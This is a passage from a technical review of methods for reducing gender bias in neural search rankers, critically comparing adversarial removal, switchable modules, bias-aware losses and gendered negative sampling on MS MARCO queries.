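But a loss that isn't significant may still be large. With 215 queries, an 11% fall in MRR, from 0.188 to 0.167, wasn't significant for the two-layer ranker with $\beta$ at 1. Neither was the 11% fall in recall, from 0.406 to 0.360, in the last row of the table. The MRR of 0.215 is the best single estimate and may well be right, but it is also compatible with a true loss of several percent, perhaps as much as a tenth.

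The way they selected versions adds some uncertainty. They chose and tested versions on the same 215 queries, using five-fold cross-validation. They picked the best version on four-fifths of the queries, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every fifth had served as the test. This keeps lucky results on the queries used for selection from inflating the test scores. However, each row of the table may mix results from up to five versions, and which values of $\beta$ work well became clear only from the results. Someone running a search engine has to pick one version and use it on new queries.

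All 245 test queries were ones for which gendered results seemed undesirable, so the published figures don't measure how AdvBert affects searches where gender matters, such as those about pregnancy.

### Why the removal can fail

The objective contains no term for the order of the results. Rekabsaz and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the link between a gender-blind vector and a neutral list as a hypothesis to test. In the ideal case, the score would be independent of whether a passage is gendered, so the top ten would contain about the same proportion of gendered text as the candidates, and NFaiRR would be close to that of a random order. Removing gender information can't improve NFaiRR much beyond that, because a ranker has to distinguish neutral passages from gendered ones to rank them higher.

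Making a ranker's representations blind to gender also limits how well it can rank by relevance whenever relevance and gendered wording are correlated, as theoretical work on such representations confirms. Here, the passages marked as relevant are less neutral than the candidates as a whole, so a score that is independent of gendered wording can't follow relevance perfectly. The table is consistent with this. AdvBert loses no measurable relevance up to an NFaiRR of 0.900, presumably because it mostly demotes gendered passages that don't answer the question. Beyond that point, it probably also has to demote some gendered passages that answer it.

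The second difficulty is that training can be unstable. Gradient reversal pushes the encoder to make the classifier wrong, even if the encoding still reveals gender. A classifier that is wrong 90% of the time would be right 90% of the time if its answers were swapped. Once the classifier learns to swap them, the encoder has to change again, and this cycle can continue without converging. *Closing the Gender Wage Gap* (2022), a study of job recommendation, reports averages over five training runs because the adversarial process could be unstable. Zerveas and colleagues later built an adversarial dual encoder, AdvTAS-B, and found a list-wise loss more predictable.

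In *Gender disentangled representation learning in neural rankers*, Seyedsalehi, Salamat and colleagues (2025) trained AdvBert from its published code to compare it with other methods, and got far worse results than those first reported. With BERT-Mini, the four-layer network used in 2021, MRR on the 215 queries was 0.043, against 0.166 for their untreated ranker. With MiniLM, another compact language network, it was 0.009. Randomly ordering 200 candidates that include one marked passage would give about 0.015, so the MiniLM ranker did no better than chance. Its NFaiRR was 0.985, but a high score is easy to reach if the results don't have to answer the query.

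According to a footnote, these were the best results the team obtained, and AdvBert's developers confirmed them in meetings. However, for the 1,765 gender-neutral queries, the paper prints the same MRR, ARaB and NFaiRR for AdvBert with both networks. Two different networks are unlikely to agree to four decimal places, so at least one of those sets is probably a mistake. The results for the 215 queries do differ between the networks. These and the 2021 results could all be correct if AdvBert depends heavily on $\lambda$ and on when training stops, in which case good versions of it exist but are hard to reproduce.

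The third difficulty is that gender may still be in the vector when the classifier can no longer find it, because a classifier trained while the encoder is still changing may be weak. The standard check is to freeze the finished network, train a new classifier on its vectors and measure how often it predicts the attribute correctly. In 2018, Elazar and Goldberg found that when they trained text classification networks this way, the adversary performed no better than chance during training, but a new classifier trained afterwards still recovered demographic attributes of the writers.

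Something similar happened with word vectors. An early remedy identified the direction in which "he" differs from "she" and removed it from the vectors of other words. Gonen and Goldberg's *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) clustered the treated vectors of the 1,000 most gender-biased words into two groups. The groups matched the words' original gender bias with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before the treatment. For rankers built on word vectors, *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* found that removing the gender direction reduced stereotyping only moderately. Removing it even from words such as "woman" gave nearly identical results.

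Rekabsaz and colleagues report no test with a new classifier, so it is unknown how much gender information AdvBert's vectors still contain. The closest evidence on search models is from *MultiContrievers* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024), which trained 25 dual encoders from 25 BERT networks that differed only in their random starting points and the order of their data. A new classifier could extract gender from the dual encoders' vectors of biographies 9% to 47% more easily, depending on the network, than from those of the original BERT networks, so learning to search had made gender more accessible.

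When they then removed gender from the vectors, the gender bias persisted, and they suggest that it comes from the queries or the documents. They measured bias as the difference in search quality between questions about women and questions about men, not as neutrality or ARaB. Still, the result shows that a gap between groups doesn't have to come from gender information in the vectors. The networks with more accessible gender information also performed better on questions that specify a man or a woman.

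The 25 dual encoders also differed widely in search performance, and the best on one benchmark could be among the worst on another. On half of the 14 benchmarks, a lucky random initialization could improve performance more than training on labelled data could. This is a problem for much of the work on fair rankers, because many comparisons rely on a single training run per setting.

### Modules that can be switched off

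AdvBert is permanently changed, and that is a drawback for a search engine that gets both "how to become CEO?" and "earliest pregnancy symptoms". The second query needs gender information and the first doesn't. Three related projects, all involving researchers from Linz, therefore put the removal of gender into an extra component that an operator can switch on for some queries and off for others. (For image search, other researchers have left the model alone and trained only a short prompt against an adversary.)

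*Parameter-efficient Modularised Bias Mitigation via AdapterFusion* (Kumar, Lesota and colleagues, 2023) uses adapters, small networks inserted into a large one whose own weights stay fixed. One adapter learns the task, and a second learns only from the reversed gradients of a gender classifier. A fusion layer then learns to combine their outputs. Using the task adapter alone restores the original behaviour. For BERT-Base, the full method required training 25 million weights instead of 113 million.

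In *Modular and On-demand Bias Mitigation with Attribute-Removal Subnetworks*, Hauzenberger, Masoudian and colleagues (2022) stored the removal as a list of changes to the network's existing weights. If $\theta$ stands for those weights, the treated network uses $\theta+\delta$, and a penalty on the number of non-zero entries in $\delta$ limits how many weights change. They capped this number at 1% of the weights in BERT-Base. Removing gender required changing 0.27% of the weights on one dataset and 0.01% on another. Separately trained changes for gender and age lost little effectiveness when added together.

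Masoudian, Volaucnik and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Controllable Bias Mitigation for Classification and Retrieval using Gate Adapters*, replaced the on-off switch with a dial. After each layer of the network, a gate multiplies every number by a value between 0 and 1:

$$\text{gate}_\omega(v)=1-\frac{\log_2(\omega+1)}{1+e^{v}}$$

The network computes $v$ from the layer's output, and the operator sets $\omega$. At $\omega=0$ every gate is 1 and has no effect. If $v$ is −2, the gate is 0.48 at $\omega=0.5$ and 0.12 at $\omega=1$, where it removes 88% of the value it multiplies. Training uses only $\omega=1$ for the gates, and the operator can choose settings between 0 and 1 without further training.

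All three groups ran the test with new classifiers, but on text classification rather than search. One task was to identify a person's occupation from a short biography without names or pronouns. The other was to detect hate speech in tweets, where the protected attribute was dialect, automatically labelled as African American or White American. The table shows the percentage of cases in which new classifiers recovered gender from the biographies and dialect from the tweets with BERT-Base, where chance is 50%.

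| Source | Untreated | Whole network trained adversarially | Removable module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 67.2 / 95.9 | 58.4 / 73.0 | 58.9 / 73.5 |
| Hauzenberger and colleagues | 67.2 / 93.0 | 56.9 / 84.5 | 53.7 / 75.4 |
| Masoudian and colleagues | 67.3 / 92.9 | 60.8 / 84.4 | 58.7 / 67.5 |

No treatment reduced detection of both attributes to chance. Gender came fairly close, but it was hard to detect in the first place because the biographies contained no pronouns. Search passages do contain pronouns, so the dialect figures may be a better guide to what would happen in a ranker. Adversarial training also gave variable results. In the middle column, essentially the same method on the same tweets left dialect recoverable 73% of the time in one paper and 84% in the other two, a difference about as large as those between methods.

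The treatments hardly affected accuracy on occupations, which stayed between 84% and 85%. One method that Kumar and colleagues used for comparison repeatedly removes from the final vector any direction that a simple classifier could use to predict gender. It did reduce accuracy on gender to chance, at 50.5%, but accuracy on occupations fell from 85% to 66%. The other treatments may preserve accuracy on occupations partly because they leave some gender information in place.

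Other ways of removing gender information did no better than an adversary. Hauzenberger and colleagues also tried a loss that pulls the two groups' vectors together without a classifier. When they trained the whole network this way, new classifiers still recovered gender 61.7% of the time, compared with 56.9% after adversarial training.

Only the gates have been tested on search. Masoudian and colleagues trained them for that test with a list-wise loss that favours neutral documents, so the result is evidence about modules but not about adversarial removal. On the 215 sensitive queries, their starting ranker, which used DistilBERT, a reduced version of BERT, had an MRR of 0.234 and an NFaiRR of 0.904. Retraining the whole network raised NFaiRR to 0.972 but cut MRR to 0.079, while gates at full strength reached an NFaiRR of 0.970 with an MRR of 0.168. At a milder setting, the gates had an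 MRR of 0.208 and an NFaiRR of 0.942, while a retrained network with almost the same NFaiRR, 0.943, had an MRR of 0.183. These are averages over three training runs, which varied little.

An operator can use this control to make a ranker less fair as easily as fairer, without retraining it. Masoudian and colleagues themselves warn against using it where fairness is a high priority, as in job recommendation.

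### Moving gender into a separate part of the vector

In 2025, Seyedsalehi and colleagues mainly proposed separating gender information instead of removing it. They split the cross-encoder's vector into two parts. One small network computes relevance from the first part, another predicts gender from the second, and training minimises a weighted sum of their losses. At search time, the ranker uses only the first part.

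The loss rewards gender information in the second part but doesn't penalise it in the first, so the information can stay there if it helps the ranking. Seyedsalehi and colleagues see this as an advantage and give the example of "rsm meaning home care", one of the 215 sensitive queries. The marked passage explains that RSM is a medical assistance group for children, low-income families, pregnant women and women with breast or cervical cancer. The passage is one-sided according to the word lists, but it is also the right answer.

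The results depend on the network. With MiniLM, MRR on the 215 queries rose from 0.160 to 0.188 and NFaiRR from 0.811 to 0.866. With BERT-Mini, NFaiRR rose from 0.827 to 0.858, but MRR fell from 0.166 to 0.140. The pattern was the same on the 1,765 queries, where BERT-Mini's MRR fell by 22% and its NFaiRR rose by 0.026. The paper's claim that the method improves retrieval effectiveness therefore holds only for MiniLM.

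Unlike the evaluation of AdvBert, this one included queries about men or women. The untreated ranker had an MRR of 0.394 on 1,405 male queries and 0.318 on 1,405 female ones. After the split, the scores rose to 0.409 and 0.351, and the gap between them narrowed from 19% to 14% of the male score.

Seyedsalehi and colleagues also tried adding an adversary to remove gender information from the first part. It trains the encoder to make the gender classifier as uncertain as possible rather than as wrong as possible, which avoids the weakness of gradient reversal. They judged it ineffective, but the figures are mixed. With MiniLM, NFaiRR on the 215 queries rose further, from 0.866 to 0.888, but MRR dropped back to 0.166 and term-frequency ARaB nearly tripled, from 0.046 to 0.124. With BERT-Mini, NFaiRR fell from 0.858 to 0.831. Training took about six times as long.

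They looked for gender in the first part, which was supposed to contain only meaning, with an association test rather than a newly trained classifier. The test compares the vectors of sentences such as "This is a mother" and "This is a father" with those of sentences about the arts and the sciences. A high score means that sentences about women are closer to those about the arts, and sentences about men to those about science. The score fell from 0.482 to 0.368 for MiniLM and from 0.256 to 0.214 for BERT-Mini. More than three-quarters of the association remained in both models, so "disentangled" is too strong a word.

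### Turning down the gendered components of words

In the methods so far, gender information is spread across a vector whose individual numbers people can't interpret. *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture* (Afzali, Velae and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model with a more transparent structure, called a Backpack model. It gives each word several fixed "sense" vectors, which capture different aspects of the word. It represents a text as the sum of its words' sense vectors, weighted according to context. Afzali and colleagues trained a Backpack model with 170 million parameters to rank passages.

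To find the gendered senses, they took pairs such as "he" and "she" or "man" and "woman" and compared the two words sense by sense. If the third sense vector of "he" points in nearly the opposite direction to the third sense vector of "she", then the third sense separates the genders. They averaged this over all the pairs, picked the two most gender-sensitive senses, and multiplied the contribution of those two by a factor below 1 whenever the ranker scored a passage. This needs no adversary and no retraining, and an operator can change the factor from one query to the next. (The paper calls the factor λ, but here a smaller value means stronger treatment.)

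Halving the two senses reduced relevance only slightly. MRR@10 on the standard MS MARCO test queries fell from 0.334 to 0.325, still above the 0.316 of a GPT-2 ranker of the same size. Bias also fell only slightly. On the 1,765 gender-neutral queries, term-frequency ARaB for the top ten fell from 0.064 to 0.056 and Boolean ARaB from 0.047 to 0.042, compared with 0.063 and 0.044 for BM25. Afzali and colleagues didn't try a factor below 0.5, so it isn't known how much bias would remain, or how much relevance would be lost, if the two senses were switched off completely. They also didn't report NFaiRR or compare their ranker with AdvBert. We can't tell from ARaB alone whether the treated ranker returns less gendered text or just a more even mix of it.

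## Pairwise losses that penalise biased documents

The methods described so far change how a ranker represents text. A bias-aware loss keeps the network's architecture and changes the target scores in training, so that a gendered passage that doesn't answer the query should score below an equally unhelpful neutral one. SeyedSalehi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2022) proposed this loss as an alternative to AdvBert in *Bias-aware Fair Neural Ranking for Addressing Stereotypical Gender Biases*.

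The ordinary pairwise loss asks a relevant passage $d^+$ to outscore an irrelevant one $d^-$ by a margin $m$. SeyedSalehi and colleagues turn the gendered words in the irrelevant passage into a bias score $\Psi(d^-)$ and add it to that passage's relevance score during training:

$$\mathcal{L}=\max\bigl(0,\;m-s(q,d^+)+s(q,d^-)+\Psi(d^-)\bigr)$$

Adding $\Psi(d^-)$ to the irrelevant passage's score has the same effect as adding it to the margin, so the relevant passage has to outscore the irrelevant one by $m+\Psi(d^-)$ instead of $m$.

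Suppose the marked passage for the governor query scores 2.5 and two unmarked passages score 1.2 each, one neutral and the other with a bias score of 0.6 (all numbers are invented). With a margin of 1, the neutral passage gives 1 − 2.5 + 1.2 = −0.3, so its loss is 0 and training doesn't widen its gap from the marked passage. The biased passage gives −0.3 + 0.6 = 0.3, so training widens its gap from 1.3 to 1.6. If the marked passage stays at 2.5, the neutral passage can score up to 1.5 with no loss, but the biased one only up to 0.9.

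The network does not use the bias score at search time, so the method works only if it has learned to give gendered wording a lower ranking score.

A larger bias score makes training push the irrelevant passage's score down for longer, but not harder. As long as the loss is above 0, lowering that passage's score reduces the loss at the same rate, whatever the bias. Seyedsalehi's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Mitigating Gender Bias in Neural Retrieval Systems*, includes a lemma that the push grows steadily with the bias score. The proof relies on a term for how the bias score changes when the network's weights change. A word count doesn't depend on the weights, so that term is zero.

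SeyedSalehi and colleagues also argue that the penalty does not harm relevance, since it never applies to relevant passages, but it can still lower those passages' scores. The network scores all passages with the same parameters, so if it learns to give lower scores to passages containing "he" and "his", it will do so even when they answer the query.

### Results against AdvBert

In their 2022 experiments, SeyedSalehi and colleagues used cross-encoders built on five small language models. For two of these models, BERT-Mini and BERT-Tiny, they could compare their loss with published AdvBert results on the 215 sensitive queries. The bias scores, LIWC (lower is better) and ARaB (0 is balanced), are calculated on the top ten results.

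| Network | Training | Change in MRR | LIWC | Term-frequency ARaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Mini | Ordinary | – | 0.654 | 0.006 |
| BERT-Mini | Bias-aware loss | −7% | 0.595 | 0.005 |
| BERT-Mini | AdvBert | −20% to −25% | 0.426 | −0.002 |
| BERT-Tiny | Ordinary | – | 0.664 | −0.031 |
| BERT-Tiny | Bias-aware loss | +10% | 0.619 | −0.023 |
| BERT-Tiny | AdvBert | −19% to −22% | 0.467 | 0.009 |

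The bias-aware loss reduced relevance far less than AdvBert did, but it also removed far less bias. It lowered LIWC by 9% and 7%, while AdvBert lowered it by 35% and 30%. (The paper reports 28% and 25% for AdvBert because it measures those reductions from the bias-aware ranker instead of the ranker without bias mitigation.) ARaB adds little to this comparison because BERT-Mini's initial skew was only 0.006, so the reported 22% reduction is about 0.001.

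The comparison probably understates AdvBert's performance. Drops in relevance this large match those of the most neutral versions that Rekabsaz and colleagues published, and a milder four-layer version lost almost no MRR. SeyedSalehi and colleagues didn't report NFaiRR, so we can't tell whether their loss function does better than an equally neutral AdvBert.

With the other three networks, MRR on the 215 queries changed by about 2% in either direction. LIWC fell by 4% to 5% for two of them and rose by 3% for the third, DistilRoBERTa. Results were steadier on the 1,765 gender-neutral queries, where MRR changed by between −4% and +3%, and LIWC fell by 3% to 8% for all five networks. Term-frequency ARaB fell by 7% to 14% for three networks and did not change for the two BERT networks.

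The paper gives no significance tests. In the AdvBert experiments, an 11% fall in MRR on the same 215 queries wasn't significant, so BERT-Tiny's 10% gain and BERT-Mini's 7% loss may both be noise. The 2022 results support at most a small reduction in gendered wording with little or no loss of relevance.

### Penalising relevant passages as well

SeyedSalehi and colleagues first wrote the loss with a penalty on relevant passages too, subtracting the bias score from the relevant passage's score. Because the loss already subtracts the relevant passage's score, the two minus signs cancel and the bias score is added to the margin, which becomes $m+\Psi(d^+)+\Psi(d^-)$.

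If the passage labelled relevant has a bias score of 0.6 and the other passage is neutral, the relevant passage must outscore the other by 1.6 instead of 1. Training therefore raises the biased passage's score more than it would raise a neutral passage's, which is the opposite of the intended effect.

They dropped this term because most MS MARCO queries have only one passage marked relevant, and penalising it might leave the ranker unable to learn what relevance is. They also didn't want the ranker to return neutral passages that don't answer the question.

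To demote a biased relevant passage, the loss has to treat it as if it already scored higher than it does. Training then stops pulling it up sooner. Seyedsalehi, Zihayat and Bagheri (2025) make this correction in their regularisation framework, where the margin is

$$m'=m-\lambda\,\Psi(d^+)+\lambda\,\Psi(d^-)$$

With $\lambda$ at 1, the same marked passage has to win by only 0.4.

A large enough fairness weight $\lambda$ can also effectively remove data from training. The framework passes relevance scores through the tanh function, which keeps them between −1 and 1, so two scores never differ by more than 2. With a margin of 1, a relevant passage with a bias score of 1, and $\lambda$ at 5, the required margin is −4 if only relevant passages are penalised. Even the worst possible ranking satisfies this, so the ranker learns nothing from pairs containing that passage. Seyedsalehi and colleagues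 tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 5 with BERT-Mini and found that NFaiRR rose and MRR fell as $\lambda$ increased. The removal of more gendered relevant passages from training would explain at least part of the fall in MRR.

The framework's bias score, as published, would favour male text. The formula gives +1 to a passage with only female words, −1 to one with only male words, and 0 to one with both or neither. A negative score turns the penalty into a bonus. With a margin of 1 and $\lambda$ at 0.5, an irrelevant passage has to score 1.5 below the relevant one if it is about women, but only 0.5 below if it is about men. A relevant passage has to score 0.5 above the irrelevant one if it is about women, and 1.5 above if it is about men.

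The results don't match that. The untreated ranker had an ARaB above 0, which normally means a male skew, and the penalties reduced it. They also raised NFaiRR, which treats the two genders alike. Seyedsalehi's thesis reports the same results but takes the bias score from the term-frequency version of ARaB, and its lemma assumes that the score is never negative. The experiments most likely used an unsigned score or one that is positive for male text. Taking the absolute value of the score in a reimplementation would prevent the loss from penalising one gender and rewarding the other.

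### Six penalties and rewards

The 2025 framework also has a version that rewards neutral passages instead of penalising biased ones. It subtracts $\lambda$ times the passage's neutrality $\omega(d)$ from its score, and the margin becomes

$$m'=m+\lambda\,\omega(d^+)-\lambda\,\omega(d^-)$$

Neutral answers then have to win by more, and neutral passages that don't answer the query may stay closer to the top.

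Applying the penalty or the reward to relevant passages, irrelevant passages or both gives six variants. Seyedsalehi and colleagues trained each on 3 million MS MARCO pairs and averaged the results over five runs. The table shows the percentage change in the top ten relative to the untreated BERT-Mini ranker, first for the 215 sensitive queries and then for the 1,765 gender-neutral ones.

| Variant | MRR | NFaiRR |
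|---|---|---|
| Penalise biased irrelevant passages | −3.5 / −7.7 | +1.8 / +0.9 |
| Penalise biased relevant passages | +10.7 / +1.1 | +8.2 / +8.8 |
| Penalise both | +8.8 / −3.7 | +12.0 / +15.0 |
| Reward neutral irrelevant passages | −16.0 / −28.2 | +10.6 / +11.5 |
| Reward neutral relevant passages | −5.4 / −12.6 | +8.7 / +7.7 |
| Reward both | +10.8 / −2.5 | +9.6 / +10.2 |

In 2022, SeyedSalehi and colleagues chose the variant in the first row, which improved neutrality least. Penalising relevant passages, which they had avoided for fear of losing relevance, raised MRR on both sets. The 1.1% gain on the larger set is best read as no change, because the paper's table marks it as significant but the caption of a later figure excludes it from the significant results. With ELECTRA-small, another compact language model, the gains were 13.4% and 3.4%.

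The penalty on correct answers may have improved relevance because the untreated ranker returned more gendered text than the labels justify. Its NFaiRR on the sensitive queries was 0.81, while the passages marked relevant for these queries have an estimated neutrality of about 0.88. The penalty raised the ranker's NFaiRR to 0.88, so improving fairness on these queries may also have improved relevance.

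If the bias score is one minus neutrality, penalising both relevant and irrelevant passages gives exactly the same margin as rewarding both. Rewarding only irrelevant passages is the same as penalising only those passages with a starting margin smaller by $\lambda$; for relevant passages, the starting margin is larger by $\lambda$. This suggests that penalties and rewards differ at most in the starting margin, although Seyedsalehi and colleagues describe them as asymmetric, with penalties deterring some updates and rewards reinforcing others.

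The experiments used a cruder bias score than one minus neutrality, so the match is only approximate, but the table fits it fairly well. The two "both" rows have similar MRR. Rewarding irrelevant passages lowered MRR by up to 28%, probably because most passages are neutral. With $m$ and $\lambda$ both at 1, a relevant passage would only have to score as high as a neutral irrelevant one, so training would stop before the ranker had clearly separated most pairs.

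The reductions in ARaB look larger but are harder to interpret. Penalising relevant passages lowered term-frequency ARaB by 60% and 64% with BERT-Mini. For ELECTRA-small on the sensitive queries, rewarding both kinds of passage lowered it by 136%, from 0.13 to about −0.05. The results had leaned towards men and now leaned towards women, so the size of the skew fell by 64%.

For the top twenty results, the same variant has a reported reduction of 64%, which suggests that the calculation ignored the sign. The 2022 paper did the same with ELECTRA, reporting a change in ARaB from −0.009 to 0.005 as a 46% reduction. Readers therefore can't tell from a percentage below 100 whether the skew shrank or reversed direction.

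### An untreated ranker that does equally well

Percentages also don't show the starting point, which was poor in the 2025 experiments. When Seyedsalehi and colleagues repeated the work with a pointwise loss, which scores one passage at a time, the untreated rankers were much less gendered than the untreated pairwise ones. The table gives BERT-Mini's absolute scores for the top ten results on the 215 and the 1,765 queries. The second row applies the published percentages to the first.

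| Ranker | MRR | NFaiRR | LIWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, untreated (2025) | 0.18 / 0.28 | 0.81 / 0.72 | 0.99 / 1.60 |
| Pairwise, relevant passages penalised (2025) | 0.20 / 0.28 | 0.88 / 0.78 | 0.71 / 1.28 |
| Pointwise, untreated (2025) | 0.19 / 0.28 | 0.89 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 1.25 |
| Pairwise, untreated (2022) | 0.20 / 0.29 | – | 0.65 / 1.33 |

With the best penalty, the pairwise ranker performed about as well as the untreated pointwise ranker. For ELECTRA-small, the untreated pointwise ranker was better on both relevance and fairness. On the sensitive queries, it had an MRR of 0.22 and an NFaiRR of 0.89, compared with 0.20 and 0.86 for the penalised pairwise ranker. On the larger set, it had 0.33 and 0.80, compared with 0.31 and 0.77.

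Seyedsalehi and colleagues conclude that the pairwise loss is the better foundation for a fair ranker because its percentage improvements are larger, but the absolute scores support the opposite conclusion. The pairwise loss may not explain why the 2025 baseline was so biased, since in 2022 the same network, toolkit and type of loss had produced a far less gendered ranker. Something else about the 2025 training probably made the baseline more biased, which left more bias for the penalty to remove.

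The methods achieved much less when the starting point was better. With the pointwise loss, penalising relevant passages raised NFaiRR by only 0.6% to 1.9% and changed MRR by −8.6% to +1.0%. Penalising both kinds of passage raised NFaiRR by 2% to 5% and lowered MRR by 4% to 15%. Rewarding both kinds lowered NFaiRR by 2% to 5%. The pointwise formula should push neutral passages up, so this drop may indicate a mistake in the implementation. Together with the modest changes of 2022, these results cast doubt on whether a penalty would make a well-trained ranker much fairer.

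The 2025 comparison with other methods starts from the same weak baseline. Seyedsalehi and colleagues report that penalising relevant passages reduced bias more than AdvBert or biased negative sampling did, and about as much as CODER while lowering MRR far less. (CODER is a dual encoder trained with a list-wise loss, though they describe it as a convolutional method.) *Self-Paced Fair Ranking with Loss as a Proxy for Bias*, a later manuscript from the same group's website, reports that giving less weight to hard examples early in training produces less bias and higher MRR than the bias-aware loss.

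### Equal accuracy for male and female answers

A gender penalty can also target differences in how well search works for each group. In *Debiasing Neural Retrieval via In-batch Balancing Regularization*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2022) label every passage male, female or neutral according to which gender's words carry more weight in it. They then compare how well their dual encoder finds the right passage when it is labelled male and when it is labelled female.

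The method starts from pairwise ranking fairness (PRF), which other researchers had proposed for recommendation systems. For one query, PRF is the share of irrelevant passages that the relevant passage outscores. If the relevant passage outscores 150 of 199 irrelevant passages, PRF is about 0.75. A fair ranker has the same average PRF for queries with male answers as for queries with female answers.

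This requirement places no limit on how gendered the results are. A ranker could fill every results page with passages about men and still meet it, as long as it ranked male and female answers equally well on average. Queries with neutral answers don't count towards it.

PRF can't serve directly as a training target, because it stays constant while scores shift and then jumps when two passages change places. Li and colleagues therefore multiply it by the square of the relevant passage's score $R$ and take the root. With one relevant passage per query, this gives

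$$\mathrm{nPRF}=R\,\sqrt{\mathrm{PRF}}$$

For a score of 0.8 and a PRF of 0.75, nPRF is 0.69. Training can now change nPRF, but only through $R$, and this opens a loophole. A dual encoder's scores are dot products, so halving the length of the query vector halves every score, and nPRF with it, without changing the order of the results.

Li and colleagues tried two penalties, both computed over a batch of up to 150 queries. The first takes every pair of one query with a male answer and one with a female answer, squares the difference in nPRF, and averages. If the two groups have means $\mu_m$ and $\mu_f$ and variances $\sigma_m^2$ and $\sigma_f^2$, this average equals

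$$(\mu_m-\mu_f)^2+\sigma_m^2+\sigma_f^2$$

For means of 0.6 and 0.5 and variances of 0.04, the penalty is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.09. A ninth of this comes from the difference between the groups, and the rest comes from differences in query difficulty that are unrelated to gender.

The second penalty is the square of the T-statistic, which statisticians use to judge whether two averages really differ:

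$$T^2=\frac{(\mu_m-\mu_f)^2}{\sigma_m^2/n_m+\sigma_f^2/n_f}$$

$n_m$ and $n_f$ are the numbers of queries in the two groups. The printed formula squares the difference between the means once too often, presumably by mistake. With the same means and variances, the penalty is 3.75 for 60 queries with male answers and 20 with female answers, but 0.375 for 6 and 2. A difference based on few examples is therefore penalised only lightly, which is useful because male answers were more common than female ones in training.

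All treated rows in the table use the hand-picked fairness weight, rather than the better of the hand-picked and learned weights. The accuracy gap is the difference in average PRF between the two groups. The last column shows the male-minus-female skew of the top ten results, where 0 is balanced.

| Dual encoder | Penalty | MRR | Recall | Accuracy gap | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Tiny | None | 0.164 | 0.357 | 0.005 | 0.079 |
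| BERT-Tiny | Pairwise difference | 0.112 | 0.238 | 0.034 | 0.083 |
| BERT-Tiny | T-statistic | 0.170 | 0.349 | 0.001 | 0.075 |
| BERT-Mini | None | 0.205 | 0.429 | 0.043 | 0.011 |
| BERT-Mini | Pairwise difference | 0.213 | 0.381 | 0.034 | 0.025 |
| BERT-Mini | T-statistic | 0.193 | 0.365 | 0.000 | 0.012 |

The T-statistic penalty closed BERT-Mini's gap of 4.3 percentage points. It also lowered recall: the ranker found the right passage in the top ten for 46 of the 126 test queries instead of 54. BERT-Tiny's gap was only half a point before treatment, so its 80% reduction is unimportant. The pairwise-difference penalty increased BERT-Tiny's gap almost sevenfold and cut its MRR by a third.

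Neither penalty reduced the skew of the top ten much. Li and colleagues explain that their accuracy gap depends on the whole list, whereas the skew depends only on the top of it. A more basic reason is that equal accuracy and balanced content are different goals.

The test set is too small for firm conclusions, especially since only queries with gendered answers contribute to the gap. Li and colleagues report averaging ten runs, but every recall figure corresponds to a whole number of queries out of 126, which would rarely happen with such averages. If the figures come from single runs, chance could account for many of the differences.

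### Training and testing with the same words

A ranker trained to avoid certain words will usually do well on a test that counts those words. The 2025 penalty uses the same male and female magnitudes as ARaB, and the reward uses the same neutrality score that NFaiRR adds up. Improvements on the matching measure show that training met its objective, but they are weak evidence that the results became fairer more broadly.

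Scoring the penalties with NFaiRR and LIWC is a better test, because these metrics use other word lists and formulas. But they also count gendered words, so a passage that the penalty wrongly treats as neutral, such as the clinical note about a boy and his mother, can still pass the test. Mousavian and colleagues propose a more independent measure, Class-wise Weighted Exposure. A language model labels each passage male, female or neutral, and the score combines the exposure of neutral passages with the difference between male and female exposure. None of the studies of penalty losses used such labels or asked people to judge the results.

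All of these studies also used small or compressed networks and English passages from MS MARCO. Larger rankers may infer gender from cues that no word list contains, such as a surname or a job history, so they could rely less on pronouns without changing who the results describe.

The bias-aware losses also score a passage's bias without considering the query, so they penalise the word "she" equally whether someone searches for "how important is a governor?" or "earliest pregnancy symptoms". Most good answers to the second query refer to women, and the editors usually marked only one of them as relevant. The loss treats the others as irrelevant and biased, and pushes them below neutral passages that may have nothing to do with pregnancy. Neither the 2022 nor the 2025 experiments included queries of this kind, so it is unknown how much the losses harm results for people who ask them.

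## Changing the training examples instead of the loss

The bias-aware loss gives gendered wrong answers more weight in training. Showing the ranker more of these answers has a similar effect, without changing the network or the loss formula. Most work on this idea comes from the Toronto group that proposed the bias-aware loss. The group has also tried adding balanced examples and giving difficult examples less weight.

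### Gendered passages as wrong answers

Rankers usually learn from one passage marked as relevant per query and a random sample of BM25's other candidates, which serve as wrong answers, or negatives. In *A Light-weight Strategy for Restraining Gender Biases in Neural Rankers*, Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2022) chose some of the negatives for their gendered wording instead. They sorted up to 1,000 unmarked candidates per query from most to least gendered, took a share $\lambda$ of the 20 negatives from the top of the list, and drew the rest at random. With $\lambda$ at 0.6, a query gets its 12 most gendered candidates and 8 random ones.

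Suppose, for illustration, that one passage in ten is gendered, among both right answers and candidates. A random sample of 20 negatives then contains about two gendered passages, and gendered wording doesn't predict relevance. With $\lambda$ at 0.6, about 13 of the 20 negatives are gendered, while the share among right answers is still one in ten. Gendered wording is now more than six times as common among wrong answers as among right ones, so a network trained with the ordinary loss learns to treat it as a sign of irrelevance. The method adds an opposing correlation to the data rather than removing an existing one.

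A poster for the study gives the example query "is a supervisor considered a manager?". The ordinary BERT ranker's top three passages included one with the words "a manager is a person who manages men". The retrained ranker moved that passage to position 22 and ranked the other two, which mention no gender, first and second.

On MS MARCO's standard development queries, a $\lambda$ of 0.6 lowered BERT-Base's MRR@10 from 0.369 to 0.358, and the drop was statistically significant only at larger values of $\lambda$. MRR fell more on the 1,765 gender-neutral queries, by 6.5% to 7.6% for three networks, while NFaiRR rose from about 0.78 to between 0.87 and 0.88. The results therefore contained much less gendered text, but they kept most of their male skew, as Boolean ARaB fell by only about a tenth.

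Bigdeli and colleagues also compared their rankers with the published AdvBert models, on the 215 sensitive queries.

| Network | Training | MRR | NFaiRR | Term-frequency ARaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Mini | Ordinary | 0.205 | 0.874 | 0.030 |
| BERT-Mini | AdvBert | 0.152 | 0.941 | 0.008 |
| BERT-Mini | Gendered negatives | 0.200 | 0.968 | 0.015 |
| BERT-Tiny | Ordinary | 0.175 | 0.869 | 0.036 |
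| BERT-Tiny | AdvBert | 0.136 | 0.926 | 0.025 |
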